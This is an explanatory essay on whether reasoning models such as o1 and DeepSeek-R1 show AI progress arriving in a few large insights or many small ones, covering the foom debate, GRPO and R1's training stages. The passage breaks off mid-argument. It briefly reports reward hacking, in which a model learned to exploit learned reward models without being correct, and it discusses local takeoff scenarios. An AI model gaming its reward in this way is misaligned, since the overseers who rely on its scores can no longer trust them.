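# Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as evidence on whether AI progress comes in large single insights

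## The dispute over lumpy and granular AI progress

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a similar model, DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download for free. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described the model's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". The two releases bear on an older dispute over whether AI progress comes mostly from a few large insights or from many small ones, and whether a developer that found a large one could leave all the others behind.

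The language models behind chat assistants begin as base models, which are trained on a very large body of text just to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Such a model often solves more problems when the user asks it to go step by step, because it then writes out intermediate steps before the final answer, and each step can build on the earlier ones. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing o1 as a specialized extension of this prompting trick, which dates from 2022. Developers train reasoning models, chiefly by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to write long chains of thought without being asked.

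Long chains of thought take more computation than short ones. The computation a model uses while it answers is called test-time compute. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy in competition mathematics rose smoothly with both training compute and test-time compute. A model can also use test-time compute to attempt a problem many times. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring function picked the best of 1,000.

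### From a large insight to a runaway lead

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, puts the dispute in terms of how lumpy progress is. Hanson wrote in 2018 that progress is lumpy when it arrives in "fewer larger packages" than usual. A field's progress is lumpier when more of its total value comes from a few large advances, and granular when it consists mostly of many small ones.

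Lumpiness is defined by shares of value, so a field can have some large advances without being lumpy. Hanson has said that insights probably follow something like a power law, with many of small scope and a few of large scope. A power law can describe either a lumpy or a granular field, depending on its exponent. In the simplest kind, the fraction of advances larger than *x* falls off as *x*^(−α), with α above 1, and the largest fraction *p* of advances holds a share *p*^(1 − 1/α) of the total value. The top one per cent of advances therefore holds about 5% of the value if α is 3, and about two thirds if α is 1.1. Hanson claims, based on the economic literature about innovation, that most fields are towards the granular end, including computer science and AI so far.

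Hanson cares about lumpiness because it would affect competition between AI projects. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of all others; older writings often call a very fast version of this "foom". Hanson reasons that if progress is lumpy, a team that makes a big advance might jump well ahead of its rivals. If progress is granular, every team has some of the small advances and lacks others, so nobody gets very far in front.

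In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson described how much would have to happen between a single jump and a takeover. In his scenario, many powerful insights into the architecture of thinking, meaning the general design of a mind rather than the knowledge it holds, remain undiscovered. One team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it. The AI then searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, finds one, rebuilds itself to use it, and searches again. After some rounds, it learns so well that within weeks it knows more than the rest of the world put together. Hanson does not count the general advantages of software over brains, such as code that can modify itself, as insights here, because every competing team has them too.

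The argument also depends on secrecy. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes believers in a local takeoff as supposing that one team could find the crucial set of innovations first and hide it for long enough (passage reproduced in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*).

Hanson thinks an early step in this chain fails, for reasons beyond the general record of innovation. In a 2014 post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, that a system with such breadth probably needs thousands of good components, and that no small project could improve so many of them faster than everyone else together. If better software makes it easier to write better software, outsiders benefit from that too. In 2016 he compared firms with nations. One secret innovation can transform a firm's product, so firms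 have lumpy fortunes. Single innovations matter much less to a nation because it combines the work of many firms. An AI with human-level competence across the economy would have the breadth of a nation, so he expects many teams to build it, with a lot of sharing between them.

The comparison holds only if broad competence is a sum of separately improved parts. It would fail if one general method raised performance on most tasks at once. Hanson conceded part of this in *Foom Update*, granting that recent large neural networks with relatively simple designs did well on an impressively wide range of tasks, and that architecture substantially influenced their performance. He did not find that influence clearly out of line with earlier AI systems. He also pointed out that the best of the new systems were not much better than the second and third best. This concerns how far one system leads its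 rivals, which is a separate question from whether the underlying idea was large.

### The case for a few deep insights

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, took the other side in a debate that began on Hanson's blog in 2008. The two men collected it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a fast, local rise in capability, over weeks or hours instead of years, because he thought few insights were missing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review that checks both men's predictions against the text of the debate, reports that he put the number of missing insights at "about ten" and at one point suggested that just one or two important ones might be enough. Hanson answered that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the key ones, and that these usually accumulate in a large community of builders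 and users.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the human brain. Humans are far more capable than their close relatives, chimpanzees, none of which can work as a scientist, although evolution had little time to make the two species different. He infers that a modest change in brain architecture produced a large and very general gain in ability. Hanson attributes the gap to culture. In his account, language let people pass on what they had learned, and the benefits of culture, slight at first, began to accumulate once it passed a threshold, so the brains need not differ much. He also notes that whatever first set humans apart did not immediately increase the population they could support but led to faster growth afterwards, as one would expect from a better way of spreading innovations.

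The comparison with apes has settled little, since both explanations predict what happened, but it does show what each side would accept as evidence. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he would be influenced by important architectural differences between human and other primate brains, or by examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, had already offered an example of the second kind, a program for the game Go that became stronger as its design became simpler. Hanson saw it as only one more useful tool.

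*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson on the narrow question of whether AI advances through a few large insights or many small ones. It cites the remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little things. It also argues that much of the progress since 2012 came from running known methods on far more hardware, as Hanson, unlike Yudkowsky, had said. However, the review leans towards Yudkowsky if "few insights" means that simple designs will turn out to be very general, and one commenter calls the generality of current architectures an obvious advantage to him. GPT-4 was among the newest systems the review could consider, so reasoning models, which came later, are new evidence on the question.

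### Four questions that run together

People in this debate often use "lumpy", "sudden" and "local" almost interchangeably. A comment on the debate at Econlib (2013), for instance, sides with Hanson and predicts that superintelligence will arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner" rather than in a sudden leap that gives the first mover a dramatic advantage. But suddenness and concentration don't have to go together, since a single project could draw ahead by gradual steps. At least four questions need separate answers: how large an insight is, how suddenly performance rises, how long the finder keeps the insight to itself, and how fast progress is overall.

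The size of an insight is the share of the total gain that comes from one idea. Suddenness is a property of the performance curve and can be measured without knowing anything about the ideas behind it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump in years of past progress, so a ten-year jump is a single advance equal to ten years of progress on the earlier trend. Jumps larger than that seem to be rare across technologies.

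Small ideas can together produce a sudden rise. A reader of Hanson's 2018 post gave the example of the first atomic bomb, for which many small improvements each added nothing to the largest explosion anyone could set off, but together raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Conversely, Hanson told AI Impacts that even a big insight usually needs many small matching ones before it works well, which smooths the pace of progress.

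How long a developer keeps the advantage from an insight depends on secrecy, how similar its rivals' systems are to its own, and how hard the idea is to rediscover. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with the project that made them, partly because AI projects in 2008 had such different designs that an improvement to one was of little use to another. Designs have since converged, and most laboratories now build on the transformer, a type of neural network. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges him plainly wrong on this point, because a real improvement to the transformer helps nearly everyone who uses one.

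The overall speed of progress is also a separate question, because someone can believe in a very fast takeoff and reject a local one. Hanson, for example, expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects it to happen across the world rather than inside one system.

Two hypothetical cases show that the length of a lead can have little to do with the size of the insight behind it. In the first, a laboratory finds a single training trick that doubles its model's score on every test it cares about. After the model is released, engineers elsewhere guess the trick from how the model behaves, and four rivals have it working within two weeks. Progress in this case is very lumpy, because almost all of the gain comes from one idea, but the laboratory's lead is short.

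In the second case, a laboratory spends two years making forty improvements to its data, software and training, each worth 2%, and publishes none of them. Together they multiply its performance by 1.02^40, or about 2.2. Its rivals, working alone, find ten such improvements each and multiply their performance by about 1.22. The secretive laboratory is now about 80% ahead without having had a large idea, though it will look to outsiders who see only the finished model as if it had.

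The four questions are distinct, but their answers may be correlated, which affects how unlikely a local takeoff is. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson calls very lumpy advances, advances that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project long keeps secret "each quite rare", and infers that a technology with all three features is rarer still. A commenter on the essay objected that lumpiness and breadth probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself would bring both. The objection has some force. If each feature appeared in one technology out of ten, independently of the others, one technology in a thousand would have all three. If every lumpy advance were also broad, and secrecy were still independent, one in a hundred would. Secrecy has no obvious tie to the other two, and a large, general idea may even be harder to hide, because more people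 have a use for it and are looking for it.

DeepSeek's release four months after o1-preview is direct evidence about only one of the four questions, how long a leader keeps its lead. Rivals can follow quickly because the idea was small and already partly known, or because it was large but easy to copy once someone had shown it worked. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about what OpenAI found.

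## How chains of thought are trained with reinforcement learning

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, so the fullest account of this kind of training comes from DeepSeek. The company described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised and more detailed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that September.

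### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can lead to many different chains of thought. Reinforcement learning relies on this variety. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer, has it write several complete solutions, and runs a program that checks each final answer. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens in the correct solutions more probable and those in the incorrect ones less probable. This is repeated with new problems for thousands of rounds.

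A verifiable reward is a training signal that comes from an automatic check. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model had to put its final answer in a marked box. A program compared it with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek added a format reward for placing the chain of thought between two markers before the answer. Neither reward depended on the content of the chain of thought.

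So nobody has to write or grade the reasoning, which makes the training data much cheaper. But the method assigns credit crudely. If a solution tries a failed approach and then reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the failed approach along with everything else. The method relies on averages, since steps that help should appear more often in correct solutions than steps that don't.

When developers train chatbots to be helpful, they use a second neural network to judge the responses. DeepSeek decided against this for reasoning problems because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce text that scores well with the judge without being right. Reward hacking is much harder when a program scores solutions by comparing two numbers.

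### Scoring a solution against its group

A correct answer to a problem that the model nearly always solves deserves little credit, so the algorithm needs an estimate of the expected reward. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict the final reward from a partly written solution. This network is usually about as large as the model itself. Predicting the reward is also hard when chains of thought are long, because the model may later reverse what it has written.

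Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek dropped the additional network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which came out seven months before o1-preview. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the other solutions to the same problem. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for solution *i*, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*),

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group.

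Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If seven of the eight solutions were correct, each correct one would have an advantage of only +0.38, and the incorrect one would have an advantage of −2.65. The update is therefore strongest for rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones.

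If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group contains no information about which way to adjust the model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that discards such groups. Training can therefore start only with a model that already solves some of the problems some of the time, and the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

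The advantages say which solutions should become more probable, but not by how much. GRPO takes its answer to that from PPO. Let ρᵢ be the probability of solution *i* under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase the group's average of

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*.

The clip function returns ρᵢ if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer of those two limits. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β is the weight given to that drift. The original version in *DeepSeekMath* applies the ratio and the clip to each token separately.

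If ε is 0.2 in the example above, a correct solution contributes 1.73 before any update, when ρᵢ is 1, and 2.08 once it has become 20% more probable. Making it even more probable doesn't increase its contribution. An incorrect solution goes from −0.58 to −0.46 when its probability falls by 20%, and stays there if it falls further. The clip limits the incentive to change these probabilities because the old model wrote the solutions, and they become a worse guide as the model changes. Because the formula takes the minimum, the clip never reduces the penalty for a change in the wrong direction. For example, an incorrect solution that becomes 50% more probable contributes −0.87.

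DeepSeek's settings were much looser. In the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10. Taken literally, the formula then has a lower limit of −9 and an upper limit of 11. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so the clip does nothing until a good token has become eleven times as probable. They report that this setting was crucial because a lower value cut off the learning signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked making training unstable. They also set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* removes the drift penalty altogether.

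GRPO should not be treated as the insight behind R1. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. This is one test on a fairly small model, but it suggests that GRPO mainly saves memory and tuning, and that the training loop would work with other ways of computing the update.

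### R1-Zero

After training a base model, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek skipped this step in its first experiment because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It produced R1-Zero by running reinforcement learning directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The base model had already seen worked solutions, however. According to the supplement, its training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written.

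At each training step, R1-Zero generated 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. Over 10,400 steps, it generated about 5.3 million solutions. Guo and colleagues report that its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt at each problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI had reported 74% for o1.

The solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. R1-Zero increasingly rechecked its earlier steps and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its chains of thought. DeepSeek had not rewarded length or checking. Presumably, solutions with more checking were correct more often, and the updates reinforced whatever the correct solutions contained.

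Guo and colleagues write that "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" drove this growth in length, but their methods section reports that accuracy and length both jumped when they raised the maximum length of a solution from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200. Some of the final score therefore came from allowing longer answers, a small engineering adjustment that a summary of the idea would leave out.

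R1-Zero was unusable as a product. Its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also poor at following instructions about how to format an answer, and at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered.

### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek fixed these faults in four stages, starting again from the base model. It first fine-tuned that model on a few thousand long chains of thought. These came from correct, readable R1-Zero solutions, some rewritten by people in a more conversational style and others rewritten the same way by a language model and then checked by people. According to the supplement, the motive for this stage was mainly "product-driven", because users like a model that reasons in the first person and in one language.

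DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, much as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the results.

In the third stage DeepSeek used the resulting model to write many solutions and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the combined set. (It also used this set to train smaller models.)

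The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, in which automatic checks scored answers to reasoning problems and learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the learned reward models in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because the model began to exploit them when trained with them for longer.

Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions, and Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates its competitors. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows formatting instructions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model chooses the tested model's answers to open-ended requests.

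| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After fine-tuning on a few thousand chains | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
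| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was already almost as good as R1 on the AIME, and it was better on the science questions. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples made the model much better at following instructions and much worse at mathematics, and most of the later gain on the AIME only made up for that loss. The two models were also close in independent testing by ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles. R1-Zero scored 14% on its first test set and R1 scored 15%. In programming, by contrast, the Codeforces rating rose at every stage, and by 283 points in the last one, although Guo and colleagues describe the gains in code at that stage as marginal.

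The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero scored 71.0% on the AIME and 73.3% on GPQA Diamond, while the *Nature* version reports 77.9% and 75.8%. The *Nature* version might have used a later checkpoint, taken after the jump at step 8,200, but then it would be odd for the scores on Codeforces and two other tests to be identical in both versions. Both also report 86.7% on the AIME with majority voting, but the January version took the vote over 64 solutions to each problem, while the *Nature* version plots votes over 16.

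The seven-point gap between R1-Zero's January and *Nature* figures is only about one problem on a 15-problem exam, but it affects how much of R1's ability one attributes to the simple loop. R1 scored 79.8%, a gain of 64 points over the base model's 15.6%. R1-Zero achieved 97% of that gain by the *Nature* figures and 86% by the January ones. On either version, reinforcement learning with automatic checks was enough for most of the improvement in contest mathematics, but far from enough to produce a good general assistant.

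### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

In its announcement of o1, OpenAI said large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to recognize and correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when one was not working. DeepSeek later saw similar behaviors in R1-Zero.

OpenAI's graphs show o1's accuracy rising smoothly with the computation spent on reinforcement learning and with test-time compute. Both graphs plot computation on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples. If multiplying the computation by ten adds ten percentage points, for example, the next ten points require a hundred times the original amount. ARC Prize found the same logarithmic pattern on its own puzzles when it varied the test-time compute of o1 and its successor o3.

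OpenAI did not name the algorithm, describe the rewards, or say which problems it had trained on or how many. It also did not say whether training used anything like the scoring function it had used in testing. It hid o1's chains of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model instead. Its reasons were user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping the chain of thought useful for monitoring the model. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the chains are not trained to be acceptable to readers, and that without such training they might be unfit to show to users.

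Outsiders had to infer how o1 was trained from these hints. *o1 a technical primer* infers that OpenAI used no explicit search algorithm and instead trained the model to search in its chain of thought, but adds that "we don't know exactly how o1 works". R1-Zero makes that guess more plausible by showing that such a simple method can reach a similar score, but it does not show that OpenAI used the same method. OpenAI may have needed further ideas that DeepSeek did not use, or tried them and found them unnecessary, as DeepSeek did with tree search and rewards for individual steps. R1 is therefore better evidence of how few ideas such a model requires than of how many OpenAI used in o1.

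### What the recipe leaves out

The recipe for R1-Zero consists of a base model, a prompt of a few sentences, two rewards and the GRPO formula, and the January paper covers it in a few pages. Running it took much more work. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* had suggested, based only on the announcement, that scaling up such a system "must've been a substantial endeavor". The supplement, published eight months after R1, describes the work involved at DeepSeek.

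DeepSeek needed problems whose answers a program could check. It assembled about 26,000 math problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 real software bugs to fix. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them.

Building the graders took separate work. Two correct algebraic answers can look different, so comparing them requires software that can tell when two expressions are equal. Programming contest sites keep their test cases private, so for more than 7,600 contest problems, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek discarded the test cases that known correct solutions failed, then selected from the rest those that known incorrect solutions failed.

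DeepSeek divided the software for running the training loop into four parts: writing the solutions, scoring them with neural networks, checking them with rules, and updating the model. A few very long solutions can hold up a whole batch, so DeepSeek used a technique that drafts several tokens at a time to finish them sooner. Checking answers is also slow, so the system did it while other solutions were still being written. After most phases, the system moved the models out of the graphics processors' memory to make room for the next.

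The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists who did what. Two of the 18 core contributors showed that rewarding final answers alone produces long chains of thought. One proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics, and another proposed the unusually wide clipping range. Others worked on the data, rewards and evaluation for particular subjects, and six built the software that ran the training.

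## Three readings of the reasoning-model episode

People who agree on how DeepSeek trained R1 still draw different conclusions from the episode. On one reading, o1 was a lump, a single idea with a very large effect. On another, it was the point when outsiders noticed a long series of small steps. On a third, the idea was large but OpenAI could not keep it to itself.

### One large advance

The case for a lump, put as strongly as possible, goes like this:

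1. The idea behind o1 is simple: reward a language model for correct final answers, and it learns to reason at length.
2. One laboratory made the idea work before any other did.
3. The idea gave a gain comparable with those from the largest earlier innovations in AI.
4. More ideas of this kind probably remain undiscovered, and nobody can tell in advance when one will turn up.

A laboratory could therefore find the next such idea when AI is already close to a dangerous level of ability, and the gain could push its system past that level before anyone else catches up.

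This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers hold one or more of its premises, but none of those discussed here draws its conclusion from o1 and R1. Yudkowsky made his case for decisive insights years before either model existed.

R1 is the best evidence for the first premise. Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, had considered several hypotheses about how o1 worked, some of them elaborate. He concluded in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* that R1 pointed to the simplest possible approach, "guess & check". According to an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, this was surprising because researchers had long suspected that reinforcement learning could improve the reasoning of language models, but until 2024 their attempts with methods such as tree search had brought only modest gains. The simple approach then worked well on a small budget, which one Epoch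 researcher put at about $1 million for R1. The essay calls the success of reinforcement learning here "a critical discovery".

The third premise requires a scale for comparing innovations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, offered one in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, a week after R1 came out. He rates an innovation by its compute multiplier, the factor by which it reduces the cost of training a model to a given level. AI companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find one of about 2, and "every once in a while" find one of about 10. Because multipliers compound, it takes between twelve and thirteen of the smallest to match one of the largest.

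Reasoning training seems to belong near the top of that scale. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the new method. For o1 compared with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, the estimated gain on GPQA Diamond was about ninefold. Amodei, however, describes reasoning training as a rarer kind of event, in which companies find something new to scale up, rather than as a multiplier.

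Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also ranks it high. His post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) names six landmark discoveries on the way to current language models, from the neural network in the 1950s to chain of thought with test-time compute in 2024. But when he estimates how long the world might wait for another advance as revolutionary as the transformer, he counts from 2017, so he evidently does not think reasoning models were one.

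That estimate bears on the fourth premise. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* more. In its simplest form, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Nine years had passed since the transformer, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. The rule doesn't account for what researchers are working on, and Alexander treats the resulting waits as upper bounds because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

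### What Byrnes expects instead

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has given the most detailed recent argument for expecting a decisive insight. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new kind of AI will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. If so little work is needed, one small group could finish it before others noticed, and takeoff would be sharp and local even if the AI did nothing to improve itself.

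Byrnes's main evidence for this is the human brain, and he does not rely on o1. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one general learning algorithm that nobody has yet reproduced. He also thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes human knowledge a natural limit for them. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* asked whether reinforcement learning with automatic checks might get past that limit, since a model could earn rewards for solving problems that no human has solved. If it can, language models may not need replacing, and the next large insight could be one more addition to them.

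In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes accepts that training on verifiable rewards was important, but he counts it among changes that cannot sensibly be expressed as efficiency gains. He thinks the core learning algorithm has otherwise improved little since 2018, with changes other than the transformer probably making training less than ten times as efficient. He infers that once people start doing something in machine learning, they soon get close to the best possible efficiency for their data and hardware. If so, whoever finds a new kind of AI would need few further improvements, whereas Hanson would expect them to need a great many.

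Amodei's figures do not fit this history. He guesses that algorithmic progress now cuts training costs about fourfold each year, and Byrnes points out that this would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them reduces the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. If the company records that as a 1.5-fold improvement in its algorithms, and also records the new chips, it has counted part of the gain twice.

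The disagreement affects how lumpy o1 looks, because lumpiness depends on how much of the total progress a single advance accounts for. The ninefold gain from reasoning training is about three doublings. It would be one sizable advance among several next to a factor of 16,000, which is fourteen doublings. If the factor is ten, a little over three doublings, reasoning training would match everything else on Byrnes's list of core improvements since 2018. The comparison is rough, since the ninefold figure comes from one test and Byrnes himself would not convert the gain into a multiplier. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, whereas Amodei has spent years doing so.

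Byrnes concedes that when there is a lot of money to make, technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, which also weakens the fourth premise. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Whether o1 is another exception depends on whether its method would have worked on the weaker base models of a few years before.

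### Many small steps

The granular reading starts from what happened before the release:

1. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview.
2. The first version of a new method usually works only slightly better than existing ones, and developers then improve it in stages.
3. The method continued earlier work on language models.
4. Outsiders saw a leap because they saw only the versions that OpenAI chose to release.

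Conclusion: reasoning models are an example of incremental progress, and later breakthroughs will probably arrive in the same way.

The clearest statement of this view is a comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The writer calls reasoning models arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half, and also "very continuous". The writer says that large breakthroughs sometimes come within a month, but that progress is usually more incremental, and that companies smooth it further by testing new methods on a small scale first. The writer admits that progress can be jumpier because companies do large training runs only occasionally.

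In the same comment, the writer puts about 10% on a big algorithmic breakthrough that takes AI from well below very powerful to very powerful over about a month. They put about 40%, with a good deal of uncertainty, on very powerful AI emerging while a change of method invented within the previous year is making progress substantially faster, possibly only for a short time. If the two cases don't overlap, their probabilities add up to about half. So even a defender of continuity thinks a recent insight is quite likely to matter when very powerful AI arrives. The writer mostly rejects the idea that the insight would have its effect within a single month.

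The comment gives no source for the November 2023 prototype, but it probably refers to Q*, an OpenAI project then the subject of much speculation. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* traces the speculation to work that OpenAI had published, including experiments in which a second model checked solutions to math problems. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave a compatible account of o1 in an interview with Sequoia Capital, saying that it was not "an overnight thing" but the result of years of research, a lot of which did not pan out.

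But if most of those years went into approaches that o1 didn't use, they show that the idea was hard to find, and that one idea might still account for most of the gain. The granular reading depends on the stronger claim that the intermediate versions were useful, each a little better than the one before. Only OpenAI's internal results could show that directly.

Defenders of the reading also cite Epoch AI's essay, which describes reasoning models as "continuous with prior innovations". In context, that phrase is about a narrower point, how companies divide their computation between developing models and serving customers. Developers already had several ways to trade computation during training against computation during use, such as training a smaller model on more data. None of these had upset the balance, and the essay's author expects that reasoning models won't either. The essay also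 places reasoning models in a longer trend of AI systems taking on new tasks incrementally, and it predicts that AI will need further breakthroughs, in areas including long-term memory and robotics, before it can do all valuable work. But it calls the discovery critical and the results remarkable, so its author evidently thinks a very important discovery can be part of a continuing trend.

### Performance and lineage

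People who disagree about whether progress is continuous often mean different things by "continuous". Performance is continuous if the best available system improves in small steps, and lineage is continuous if each new design modifies the previous one. Alexander pictures lineage as an evolutionary tree in which current chatbots share a recent common ancestor. He asks how far back the common ancestor of chatbots and human-level AI will turn out to be.

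Confusion between the two led to an exchange between Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Byrnes recalled Greenblatt telling him that the shift from MuZero, a 2019 program that learned to play games by reinforcement learning, to language models was continuous because both were machine learning. Byrnes found that baffling, given how differently MuZero and language models work. Greenblatt replied that the paraphrase was inaccurate. He agreed that nobody had gradually developed MuZero into language models. His claim was that the change of approach had caused no large break in measures of performance such as benchmark scores. He expected the same of a future change, because developers will have a worse version of any new kind of AI before they have a full-strength one.

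A LessWrong discussion of older technologies suggests how performance can improve smoothly even when a new technology does not descend from the old one. Cars do not descend from horses, but the cars of around 1910 were only a little better than horses. One explanation is that a new approach starts out poor, enthusiasts tinker with it, and most people switch as soon as it is slightly better than what they have. Another commenter countered that few people invest in the new approach while it is worse, which leaves more room for rapid improvement once everyone switches.

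Alexander thinks AI companies' behavior keeps performance improving smoothly. As long as spending more on the existing approach brings better results, a leading laboratory has little reason to risk its money on another. If the approach stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try proposals they already have, until one works and progress continues "from wherever it left off", at about the same rate. An insight could then be indispensable, because progress would have stopped without it, and still not produce a jump. It would be large when measured by its share of the total value, but would hardly show on a graph of the best scores.

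Reasoning models are almost the reverse of the car. Their lineage is very close, since R1-Zero is just DeepSeek's base model with further training, but its AIME score rose steeply during that training. Whether a reader calls this a small step or a large one depends on whether they judge by lineage or by contest mathematics. Reasoning models are also an awkward case for Alexander. Some people, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, suggested that the gains from larger base models might be running out, but companies added the new training to a base model instead of abandoning the old approach. It is also unclear whether progress continued at the old rate, because spending on a new stage of training can bring unusually large returns at first.

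### A large insight that OpenAI could not keep

Those early returns are central to Amodei's explanation of why others could follow so soon. The argument for a short lead combines his points with those of Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when it released GPT-2:

1. Reasoning training was a major advance, because it gave developers a new way to turn computation into ability.
2. The method is simple, so a rival needs no secret ingredient beyond a strong base model, computing power and skilled staff.
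3. Several companies have all of these.
4. In its early stages, the new training is cheap enough for all of them.

Conclusion: the insight was large, but it could not give its finder a lasting lead.

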